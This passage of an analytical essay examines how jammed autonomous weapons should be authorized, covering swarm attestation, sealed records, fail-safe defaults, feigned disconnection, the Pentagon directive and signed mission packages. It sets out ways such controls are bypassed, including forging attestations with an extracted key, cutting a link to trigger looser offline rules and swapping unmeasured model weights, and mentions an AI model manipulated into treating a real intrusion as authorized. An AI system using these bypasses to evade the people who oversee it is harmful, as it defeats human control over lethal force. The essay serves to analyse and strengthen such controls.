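Checking the log also takes the same short time for a program of any size. A firing circuit could perhaps check the log during flight and stay open if the memory had changed since launch. But the prototype runs on a type of microcontroller that can address only about 64 kilobytes of memory, far less than a computer needs to recognize vehicles on video.

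Stored records are also of little use for a weapon that destroys itself, such as a loitering munition, unless it transmits them before it detonates.

### Checks among neighbouring weapons

Drones that have lost contact with headquarters may still be able to reach each other. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes an attestation method for swarms whose members move in and out of range. At a scheduled moment, every device measures its own software and compares the result with a preloaded list of good configurations. Each device also keeps a two-bit entry for every member of the swarm, with 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first it can fill in only its own entry.

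The devices then broadcast their tables repeatedly. Each device merges the tables it receives with its own using a bitwise AND, which leaves a 1 only where every table has a 1. Unknown and healthy merge into healthy (11 AND 10 = 10), while healthy and compromised merge into compromised (10 AND 00 = 00). Information spreads through the swarm this way even if no device is ever in range of all the others. Eventually a verifier can query a single healthy device and learn the state of nearly all the devices that took part.

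Ambrosin and colleagues tested PADS in simulation. In the mobile tests, devices with a radio range of up to 75 metres moved at random and broadcast twice a second. With about 8,200 devices, 95% of them had information about 95% of the reachable swarm in less than 70 seconds on average. Tests with stationary devices used up to 16,384 devices. Each message is 2n + 224 bits for a swarm of n devices, so in a swarm of 50 weapons each message would be 324 bits and take just over 3 seconds to send at 100 bits per second.

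The assumptions suit a battlefield less well. PADS needs a secure clock in every device, and its security analysis leaves out physical attacks and denial of service, even though an enemy would shoot drones down, collect the wreckage and jam the rest. In the tested version, all devices share one secret key. An enemy who extracted it from one wreck could forge reports for the whole swarm, and because "compromised" overrides "healthy", forged reports could make every drone appear compromised. Giving each device its own keys would limit the damage but take more computing.

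Another protocol, DARPA, is designed to detect physical capture. Hsu and colleagues explain that its devices exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, assuming that tampering with a device takes a noticeable amount of time. A neighbour reports any device whose heartbeat doesn't arrive. Jamming would also stop the heartbeats, so a jammed swarm could report many healthy drones as captured.

In PADS, each device verifies itself. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for groups of devices, including some in which a neighbour or a jury of several devices does the verifying. In a swarm of armed drones, such a jury could vote, with each drone allowed to fire only if at least k of its n neighbours had checked its software and signed the result.

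Suppose a drone with altered software needs signatures from three of its five neighbours. Honest neighbours will refuse, but each neighbour independently has a 5% chance of being altered too, in which case it will sign. If the drone needed only one particular neighbour's signature, it would get it 5% of the time. To get three out of five, at least three of the neighbours must be altered, and the probability of that is

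10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. A vote is therefore a serious obstacle for an enemy who has to hack or capture drones one at a time.

A vote among neighbouring weapons adds little if one party loaded them all. A depot that installs altered software in six drones can also add that software to the list of approved versions each drone carries. The drones will then sign for each other every time, and requiring 50 signatures would be no harder to satisfy than requiring three. The vote can restrain the weapons' owner only if separate parties load the voting weapons and control their lists, and a commander planning to misuse the swarm has good reason to avoid that.

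Recent work on drones still treats attestation without a central verifier as a goal. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) mentions that the HACMS research programme produced an experimental small drone with attestation. But it lists intermittent and lossy links as a threat to attestation's reliability, and names lightweight, distributed protocols for drone fleets as a direction for future research. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a vision for drone computing, describes drones that repeatedly check their own integrity in flight without a central authority, which is close to what a jammed weapon would need.

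### Altmann's sealed records

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack autonomously. Even if an army let inspectors read the control software, it could load a different version soon after they left. In 2013, he and Mark Gubrud proposed checking after each attack whether a human had controlled it. Their proposal is meant for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, but allows remotely operated ones.

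Under this scheme, the control station records the video and data that the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records events such as the launch of a missile. The army keeps both recordings in "black boxes". The station and the weapon each compute a hash of their own recording and store it with the time in a "glass box", from which an international organization periodically downloads the hashes. The organization can't reconstruct the recordings from the hashes, so it learns nothing useful about the fighting. Months later, it picks some attacks at random or because they look suspicious, and asks for the original recordings. If a recording produces the same hash as the one stored, nobody has altered it since that hash was computed.

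Jamming can prevent this scheme from proving that a link existed. The proof is a hash that the control station sends right after an attack, a copy of which is kept in the weapon's glass box. A drone that loses its link after target lock can't receive that hash, so the proof would be missing even though a person chose the target. If the weapon destroys itself, Altmann proposes that it send its recording to the control station before the attack and that both hashes be computed there. That also needs a link, and it leaves all the evidence on the owner's side. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons and the ways to cheat need further study.

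A matching hash shows only that a recording hasn't changed since the control station or weapon computed the hash, so a staged video would pass. The organization also depends on the government to hand over the recordings.

Even a perfect record can't protect the people the weapon has already hit. The prospect of an investigation may still deter a government that wants to stay in the treaty, or an officer who expects to face a court. It is much less of a deterrent to a commander who uses the weapons to seize power, because he may control both the archive and the courts by the time the organization asks for the recordings.

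### What the measurements leave out

Attestation covers only the parts of memory that the device measures. In Ahmadi and colleagues' table, all but six of the protocols measure only program memory, which holds the instructions. The weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what it recognizes, are data and may be stored elsewhere. Someone could replace weights for recognizing tanks with weights for recognizing buses without changing any instructions, and the drone would still pass attestation. The mission file, which specifies where the drone should search and what it should attack, can also go unmeasured.

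A designer can extend the measurements to both the model weights and the mission file. Weights are easier because they stay the same between flights, unless the model learns during the mission. A mission file may be new for every flight, so last month's list of approved software can't include it. Someone has to approve each file separately, usually by signing it.

The signature on a mission file shows whose key approved it, but attestation cannot establish whether the key's owner had the right to order the attack. If a commander controls the signing key, a drone with approved software, the right weights and a properly signed mission file will pass attestation whether its target is an enemy airfield or the country's own parliament.

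## What the weapon does when no answer comes

A weapon that has lost its link still has to do something when it asks for approval and hears nothing. Its default on silence is the rule for what it may do when it asks for approval, or expects a message, and nothing arrives. There are three basic kinds:

- Refuse. The weapon may not use force until an approval arrives.
- Proceed. The weapon acts as if the answer had been yes.
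- Fall back. The weapon keeps some permissions and loses others. It might go on following a target but lose permission to fire.

A weapon has a default even if its designer never chose one, because the software will do something when the wait for an answer runs out. The same weapon can have different defaults for different acts, such as refusing to attack vehicles but proceeding against a missile about to hit it.

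### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its nuclear bombers on the ground. Launching them at the first warning could save them, but the warning might be false. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the solution, a procedure called "Fail Safe". The bombers would take off and fly towards their targets, then turn for home at a set point unless the crews had received a "go" word. The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the American armed services, that on 1 March 1958 he had ordered Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers this way automatically in a defence emergency.

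The Air Force could instead have told the crews to continue unless someone recalled them. A radio failure during a false alarm would then have sent nuclear bombers on to the Soviet Union, whereas with a "go" word the same failure sends them home. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about one bomber in twenty would have turned back during a real war. The memorandum doesn't mention jamming in those tests, and an enemy trying to block the word could presumably have turned back many more.

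President Eisenhower asked whether the bombers could wait near the turning point to give a late order time to arrive. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the Joint Chiefs liked the idea. But the war plans already used almost all of each bomber's range, so without extremely favourable winds only a small percentage could circle. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the bombers as orbiting at the failsafe points until orders came, but the 1958 discussion suggests that most didn't have enough fuel to do so.

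Fuel limits a drone in the same way. A bomber that turned back could land and fly again the next day, but many attack drones can fly only once. If one of these aborts its strike, it has to crash or destroy itself, and the army loses the weapon as well as the strike.

Nothing in the bombers enforced the procedure. The crews learned it in a briefing, and a crew determined to attack could have flown past the turning point. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that a crew ordered to go on still had to check the order with base command and put the message through several cross-checks. The case shows that an air force accepted refusal for its most important weapons, but it isn't evidence that hardware can enforce refusal. The Air Force also had an unusually strong reason to accept refusal, since the alternative was starting a nuclear war by accident. A commander who loses a strike on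 a tank every time the radio fails has much less reason to accept it.

### The Tornado that didn't reply

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery is a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code, but received no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

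The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot system counted a missing reply, along with the flight path, as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The British board of inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The missing reply was the target's, not an approver's, but the system still acted like a weapon that fires when no answer comes. A reply could only have stopped the shot, so any fault that blocked the reply made the shot more likely.

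The battery also had little contact with other friendly units. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also suspected that the poor communications had made it harder for the battery to get the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

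Besides the lack of a reply, the board blamed the very broad criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence. The investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, which means that a machine following the same procedures would have fired too.

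The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, silence is poor evidence of an enemy. Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and enemy missiles never reply. For every 4,000 friendly aircraft and one missile, 40 aircraft and the missile will be silent, so a silent object is friendly about 98% of the time. The flight path should rule out most of the 40, but the Tornado's descent matched the criteria for a missile.

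Unreliable identification has remained a problem. The American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. According to an account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, and its secure communications often lost connection.

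### Browsers that accepted silence

Web browsers provide the best-documented civilian case of a system that proceeds when a check gets no answer, even if an attacker has blocked the answer. A bank's web server presents each visitor's browser with a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. If a thief steals the matching private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority's server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If the server didn't answer, browsers generally accepted the certificate anyway.

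They had practical reasons. A certificate authority's servers sometimes went down, and a browser that required an answer would then have blocked every site that used that authority. Hotel networks often blocked the query until the guest had logged in, and the login page might itself need a certificate check.

But a thief who wants to impersonate the bank usually has to control part of the victim's connection, which also lets him block the query. So although the check caught revoked certificates in ordinary use, it failed against the attacker it was meant to stop. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google then dropped most of these online checks from Chrome and instead sent the browser a list of selected revoked certificates. In 2025, Mozilla began sending desktop Firefox a compact list meant to cover all revocations on the public web.

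The industry has also shortened the life of certificates, which limits the damage when nobody hears about a revocation. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
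| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP servers in August 2025. In January 2026, it made certificates that last 160 hours available to everyone. A browser needs only a reasonably accurate clock to detect that one has expired. A thief who steals the key on the first day can use it for less than a week, even if he blocks every message to the browser.

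If a website with a short-lived certificate can't reach the authority to renew it, the certificate expires and browsers warn visitors away. Websites can tolerate this because they are nearly always online and have several days to fix a failed renewal, whereas a drone over a jammed front is cut off and doesn't have days to restore contact.

### Authority that begins when contact is lost

Some nuclear forces go further than proceeding without an answer and make lost contact one of the conditions that give a subordinate the authority to launch.

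Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who worked on the policy and management of the United Kingdom's nuclear communications, describes the British version in *United Kingdom*. Only the prime minister can order a launch, or a deputy if the prime minister has named one in a crisis and then dies. Shortly after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officer of each missile submarine, with a final instruction to follow if an attack has destroyed the leadership and so much of the communications network that no order can get through. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the instruction is. It may well be not to retaliate, but an enemy can't be sure of that, and the uncertainty is supposed to deter an attack.

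A commander who suspects such an attack has to complete a long series of steps before opening the letter. He can't simply radio home, because a missile submarine on patrol avoids transmitting. The missiles have no electronic locks, and Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch, so restraint depends on the procedure and the crew who follow it.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says it entered service in 1985. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot) describes three duty officers deep under the Urals and sensors for the tremors, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If an attack had killed the leadership, command missiles would fly high over the country and broadcast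 launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, Perimeter also checked its line to the General Staff when its sensors indicated an attack. If the line still worked, the system waited, probably for 15 minutes to an hour, and shut down if no further signs of attack appeared. If the line had failed, it passed launch authority to the officers in the bunker. HFUnderground is a wiki for radio hobbyists and a weak source for Soviet nuclear secrets, but the rule resembles American practice. According to Blair (1993), American commanders had traditionally held authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost communications with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

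These systems deliberately give more permission to launch when they lose contact, because otherwise an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders. This would be very easy to abuse if they didn't also require a second sign that is hard to fake. Blocking a submarine's radio reception wouldn't by itself convince its commander that Britain was in ruins, and cutting Perimeter's line wouldn't produce the shock of a nuclear explosion.

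A jammed drone has no equivalent second sign. Jamming is normal near the front, so offline rules that applied only after a rare, unmistakable event would almost never apply. But if jamming alone is enough to trigger the rules, anyone with a jammer can trigger them.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made two proposals about silence in essays for the Modern War Institute. In the June 2026 essay, he argues that the mechanism for authorizing actions should sit outside the AI model, at the point of action, and preferably in hardware the AI doesn't control. An attacker who can influence what a model sees can often get it to treat an action as authorized. Oktenli's example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group got an AI model to treat a real intrusion as an authorized defensive exercise.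 In the hypothetical drone, the secure element decides whether an action is authorized.

In the same essay, Oktenli proposes that a weapon pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive. A drone could still reposition or collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure, which can't be undone, would need a person's approval.

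Oktenli's August essay for the Modern War Institute considers how a weapon should regain permission to attack after losing its link and satellite navigation. Suppose its software has correctly withdrawn permission, and then the link briefly returns or a single clean position update arrives. If the software treats recovery as the exact reverse of failure, that first good reading restores full permission. The essay proposes a different rule, "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The software withdraws permission as soon as a required condition fails, and restores it only when the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source confirms it, an operator gives fresh input, or some combination of these.

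Engineers call a gap between the conditions for switching off and switching on hysteresis. A thermostat uses one so that the heating doesn't turn on and off every few seconds. In a weapon, the gap makes a large difference against patchy jamming. Suppose the drone checks its link and navigation once a second, and one check in ten happens to look clean despite the jamming. If one clean check restores permission, the probability that the drone regains it within 30 seconds is

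1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the drone instead needs five clean checks in a row, a run could start at any of 26 points in those 30 seconds. Each possible run has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so the chance of getting at least one is at most 26 × 0.00001, or about 0.026%.

The calculation assumes that clean checks occur at random, but whoever controls the jammer can turn it off for exactly five seconds. An enemy might do that after luring the drone towards a decoy or feeding it a false position, so that permission returns while the drone is tracking the wrong thing. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can also be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

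A longer waiting period makes this harder but also delays the honest user. A Hornet that dives for 4 to 9 seconds can't spend 30 seconds proving that its navigation has recovered. Of the conditions Oktenli lists, fresh operator input is the hardest for an enemy to fake, because the weapon can demand a signature, but it's also the one that needs a working link.

Oktenli also wants to tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the version of the AI model changes before the weapon fires, the permission should lapse. This would stop a drone from regaining permission while it follows an armoured vehicle and then using that permission to attack a bus that its software has started tracking instead.

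*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents in general, is stricter. It treats any automatic loosening of limits after a violation as something an attacker can exploit, and recommends that the system stop, write a log and notify a person. It argues that a wrongly blocked action is harmful but reversible, since someone can review it and allow it later, whereas nobody can reverse the harm from a wrongly permitted one. This argument is persuasive for a payment system, but in war it works better for attack than for defence. If an interceptor is wrongly blocked from firing and the incoming missile hits a block of flats, a later review can't reverse the harm.

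The evidence for Oktenli's design is thin so far. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, describes software that scores how far a vehicle can trust its sensors and assigns one of four levels of authority, from full autonomy down to disabled motors. Moving up a level requires sustained trust. In 350 simulated runs, 3.4% of actions under this software were unsafe, compared with 42.3% under a simple on-off threshold. These are Oktenli's own figures, and according to the proposal, the work is still at the simulation stage. The planned physical test uses a small rover and counts an action as unsafe if it exceeds a limit on speed or turning. That would be a useful test of switching between levels, but it would provide little evidence of whether a drone would refrain from firing at the wrong target.

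### Jamming as a safe zone

Oktenli's August essay raises the obvious military objection. If a jammed weapon loses permission to attack, an enemy can protect a headquarters or an ammunition depot by jamming continuously around it. More reliable enforcement of the authorization check makes this protection more effective.

Oktenli replies, in part, that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving the weapon's permissions alone doesn't bring back the information it has lost, so it fires on worse evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) supports this point. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications fail, but argues that current AI models are technically fragile, and that this is most dangerous in the same conditions, when no human is there to catch a mistake. The December attack on Kyiv would be an example, if Beskrestnov is right that the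 jammed Shaheds chose their own targets.

A weapon that gets no answer could lose permission to attack but still do useful work, such as navigating, watching, tracking a target, relaying data or returning to a designated area. It could even keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other types would need outside confirmation.

This makes refusal less wasteful, but a drone that only circles and tracks a depot doesn't destroy it. Jamming still protects every target that needs outside confirmation. A jammer has a limited range and reveals its position whenever it transmits, but the Hornet can stay in the air for two hours at most, so the enemy only has to keep jamming for longer than that. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) gives a proof that a system that halts for lack of valid authority will eventually resume. The proof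 assumes that the missing information becomes available again, which a persistent jammer prevents.

Jamming doesn't protect the types of target that remain open to attack, but Oktenli doesn't say whether striking them would need live approval while the link is up. If it would, losing the link removes that requirement. His reply also considers only jamming by the enemy. A commander whose request has just been turned down might welcome jamming, because it could allow the strike to go ahead without approval.

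### The argument from feigned disconnection

Feigned disconnection means cutting or blocking a weapon's link on purpose so that its offline rules apply. Suppose a general wants to destroy a building and the approver has refused. With the link down, the general's drones may attack anything in a marked area that their software classifies as a military target, and the building would qualify. The general orders the transmitter switched off. The argument that this defeats the check has three premises and a conclusion:

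1. The offline rules permit more than the online rules.
2. Someone who wants the extra permission can cut the link.
3. The weapon cannot tell deliberate cutting from jamming.
4. So the online check binds only those who choose to stay connected.

Browsers had the same problem. They accepted certificates offline that they would have rejected online. The thief controlled the connection, and the browser couldn't tell a blocked query from a broken server.

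The designer decides whether the offline rules permit more than the online ones. They didn't for the American bombers, which could only go home. But even identical rules can differ in effect, because an offline weapon can't receive a cancellation. If the approver allows a set of strikes and later cancels some of them, a connected weapon may carry out only the remaining strikes, while a weapon that lost its link before the cancellation may also carry out the cancelled ones. The table compares several designs.

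| With the link up | With the link down | Does cutting the link add permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike needs live approval | No strikes | No |
| Each strike needs live approval | May attack tanks in a marked valley | Yes |
| May attack tanks in the valley | May track tanks but not attack | No |
| May attack tanks in the valley, and nobody can cancel | The same | No |
| May attack tanks in the valley unless the approver cancels | The same, but a cancellation can't arrive | Yes, if the approver cancels |

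Even the drone that asks for approval before each strike belongs partly in the last row. Once it holds a credential, if the link is cut, whoever approved the strike can't call it off, and the drone can still carry it out until the credential expires.

The people the check is meant to restrain can usually cut the link easily. A commander can switch off the transmitter, and a crew can disconnect an antenna or fly the drone behind a hill. Neither needs a key or any skill in cryptography. If a court or legislature acts as approver, it could run its own transmitter, which the commander couldn't switch off, but he could still block reception near the weapon. The approver may notice that the link is down. If every drone at a base went silent in peacetime, someone would probably ask why. Near a front, where links fail all day, one more silent drone is only weak evidence of tampering. A weapon that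 only receives is always silent, so its silence doesn't show the approver that the link has been cut.

A weapon can sometimes distinguish jamming from a cut link by measuring the noise its radio receives. Loud noise across the band suggests a jammer, while a quiet band suggests that the transmitter has stopped or that someone has unplugged the antenna. A designer could allow the looser offline rules only when the radio detects jamming, and the general in the example would then fail. But noise measurements can't identify who caused the loss of contact. The general could borrow a jammer from his own electronic warfare unit, and the radio would detect the same kind of noise as from an enemy's jammer. If the band is quiet, an enemy may have bombed the transmitter.

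The conclusion holds to the extent that the offline rules are looser. If a disconnected drone could fire only at a radar that was guiding a missile towards it, the general couldn't destroy the building by feigning disconnection. But if the drone could attack anything that looked military, the general could feign disconnection to get around most of the approver's refusals.

A design prevents this bypass only if going offline never gives the weapon more permission. At every moment, P_off must be a subset of P_on, where P_off is what the weapon may do if someone has cut the link and P_on is what it would have been allowed to do if the link had stayed up. Noise measurements and second signs make the bypass harder, but anyone who can produce the right noise or sign can still use it.

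The army can meet the condition in two ways. It can tighten the offline rules, as the Air Force did with its bombers, and accept that jamming will protect some targets. Or it can loosen the online rules to match the offline ones, by approving a set of strikes before launch that nobody can cancel afterwards. The general then gains nothing by switching off the transmitter, but the drones will keep attacking even if the government signs a ceasefire an hour after launch.

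## Approvals loaded before launch

A pre-loaded approval is a credential that technicians place in the weapon before launch to authorize later actions within stated limits. An enemy can't jam an approval that is already on board. But the approver has to describe the permitted strikes without seeing the targets, and a loose description may cover strikes that the approver would have refused.

### The American rule for lost communications

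From 2012 until January 2023, the first version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon must not attack a target by itself unless an authorized operator had already selected it. A drone that lost its link could finish its attack on the tank its operator had chosen, but it couldn't choose another target.

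The 2023 version leaves this sentence out. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) commented on the most significant changes in the new text, and the deletion isn't among them. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he probably didn't overlook it.

The deletion may matter little because the definitions impose much of the same restriction. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one meant to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed therefore has an autonomous mode, and with a few exceptions the 2023 directive requires senior officials to review any weapon with such a mode. The old rule wasn't a complete ban either, since senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it. But it gave engineers a requirement they could test by cutting the link, whereas they now have to infer that requirement from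 a definition of what the weapon is "intended" to engage.

It's hard to tell how much the senior review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and Scharre points out that under the 2023 wording any one reviewing official can ask for the waiver.

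### What counts as a selected target

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. Scharre writes that this phrase had caused considerable confusion, and he considers the Department of Defense's 2023 definition of it the most significant clarification in the directive. Under that definition, "the tank formation at the crossroads" can qualify, but "enemy tanks in the valley" can't.

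The definition sets no time limit on a selection. Suppose an operator selects ten tanks at a crossroads, and the drone reaches them an hour later without a link. By then four have left and three from another unit have arrived. The drone's camera can recognize a tank but probably not which formation it belongs to. For fire-and-forget missiles, which raise a similar problem, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This is reasonable for a one-minute flight but becomes less reliable as flights get longer.

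A pre-loaded approval can stay within the semi-autonomous category if it names a particular vehicle or formation. If it permits attacks on a class of target, the weapon is autonomous. An autonomous weapon by definition chooses targets after activation, so a ban on attacking targets that no operator has selected would make no sense for it. The directive instead requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A jammed weapon can only end the engagement, because it can't reach an operator.

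The 2012 version required a time limit but not a geographic one. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either. The commander's intent determines the limits, so a weapon meant to search for targets across an entire province for a month complies.

The 2023 revision also made some weapons more dependent on a link. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack don't need senior review if they target equipment rather than people. Under the old text, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could walk over and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new text allows the weapon to be elsewhere and supervised over a network, and its supervisors may be unable to stop it if the network fails.

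### Policy in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and also requires a review every year. It's unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available, but it may no longer be in force.

The memorandum requires AI in national security to be controllable, meaning that people can observe what a system does and correct it when necessary. On a strict reading, a jammed drone acting on an approval loaded that morning does not meet this requirement until it lands. The Pentagon could argue that limits set before launch are a form of control, and an updated directive might settle the question.

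Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of targeting doctrine from April 2026. The revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command two months before the memo.

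Some commanders are more cautious. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit, but said humans would need confidence that it delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". To approve a strike before launch, humans have to write down that intention in a form a machine can check.

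International rules are no clearer. States reportedly agreed a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, but its status by December is uncertain. Such a text doesn't bind an army unless governments turn it into a treaty and join it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a new treaty, while the United States opposed negotiating one and preferred voluntary commitments.

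### Inside a signed mission package

A mission package is a pre-loaded approval with several fields, all covered by the same signatures. Changing any field makes the signatures invalid. This one would suit the hypothetical drone from the earlier example, if the army allowed it to find its own targets:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon identity | The public key of one drone's secure element | Any drone with a copy could use the approval |
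| Software version | Hashes of the approved program and model weights | Altered software could use a genuine approval |
| Target classes | Tracked armoured vehicles | The drone could attack anything its software ranks highly |
| Area | A 200 km² zone around a valley | The drone could attack anywhere within its range |
| Time window | 06:00 to 12:00 on one date | The approval would never run out |
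| Number of engagements | One | A drone with several bombs could keep attacking |
| Signatures | Commander, legal adviser and safety officer | Anybody could write an approval |

Campbell's January 2026 preprint has the most detailed public design for a package of approvals loaded before launch. Command, legal and safety officials each sign the package before the mission. It contains the limits of the machine's authority, machine-readable rules of engagement, and rules for reducing permissions, including a schedule that shrinks them as time passes without contact. Campbell also suggests limits on how often the machine may act, how confident it must be and how much collateral damage it may expect to cause. A separate component, which the AI can't bypass, checks every action against these limits. He estimates that checking about 100 rules would take 1 to 5 milliseconds.

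Nobody has shown that this works in a weapon. Campbell, the sole author, built no prototype, and his design is for sensing systems. In one of his two scenarios, a swarm of surveillance drones is allowed to navigate and classify objects but not attack. In the other, ground sensors only detect and report. His general table of permissions requires command approval for carrying out an engagement, and that approval may be time-limited. If approval isn't available, the machine waits. He presents the packages as satisfying the Pentagon's requirements for human oversight, but he quotes the superseded 2012 version of the directive.

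The cryptography, at least, is practical. Three post-quantum signatures of the ML-DSA type total 9,927 bytes, which would take over 13 minutes to send at 100 bits per second but almost no time over a cable. Campbell cites a measurement of 1.5 million processor cycles to check one signature on a small microcontroller. At 100 million cycles per second, the drone could check all three in 45 milliseconds.

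The secure element can check some fields much better than others. It can confirm its own identity, verify signatures, and keep a count of engagements. With a protected clock it can check the time, and with a trustworthy measurement it can check the software version. But it has no camera and no way to navigate, so it relies on the mission computer's reports for the area and the target class, the two fields that do most to protect a bus driver near the valley. That computer runs the software that the check is supposed to restrain. Campbell's separate component has the same weakness unless it has its own sensors.

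The engagement limit is harder to enforce when several weapons share it. Suppose the approver permits ten strikes by a group of 50 drones. Out of contact, each drone can count only its own strikes, so if each is allowed ten and carries enough bombs, the group could carry out 500. To guarantee no more than ten, the army has to divide the allowance before launch, for example by giving one strike each to ten drones and none to the other 40. If each drone has a 30% chance of finding a target, those ten will carry out three strikes on average. A connected group could reassign the permissions and would usually complete all ten strikes, because about 15 of the 50 drones would find a target.

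Campbell acknowledges that rules of engagement are hard to translate into limits for software. Doing so takes legal and operational judgment, the limits may capture only part of a commander's intent, and allied countries may be under different laws. For example, the law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered, but a package that permits attacks on tanks also covers a tank whose crew is standing beside it with their hands up, unless the software can recognize surrender and the package requires it to hold fire.

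A package that survives a crash can also help the enemy by showing which area the army is interested in, for how long, and what it is looking for. Campbell recommends hardware that responds to tampering and packages specific to each platform. A drone that covers one corner of the valley then needs to carry only the limits for that corner.

Who signs the package determines whom it can restrain. If all three signers work for the same general, he may be able to order them all to sign. A court or a legislative committee would be more independent. In the United States, a company probably couldn't hold one of the keys, because the White House memorandum requires that no commercial entity be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on.

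### A map with limits on autonomy

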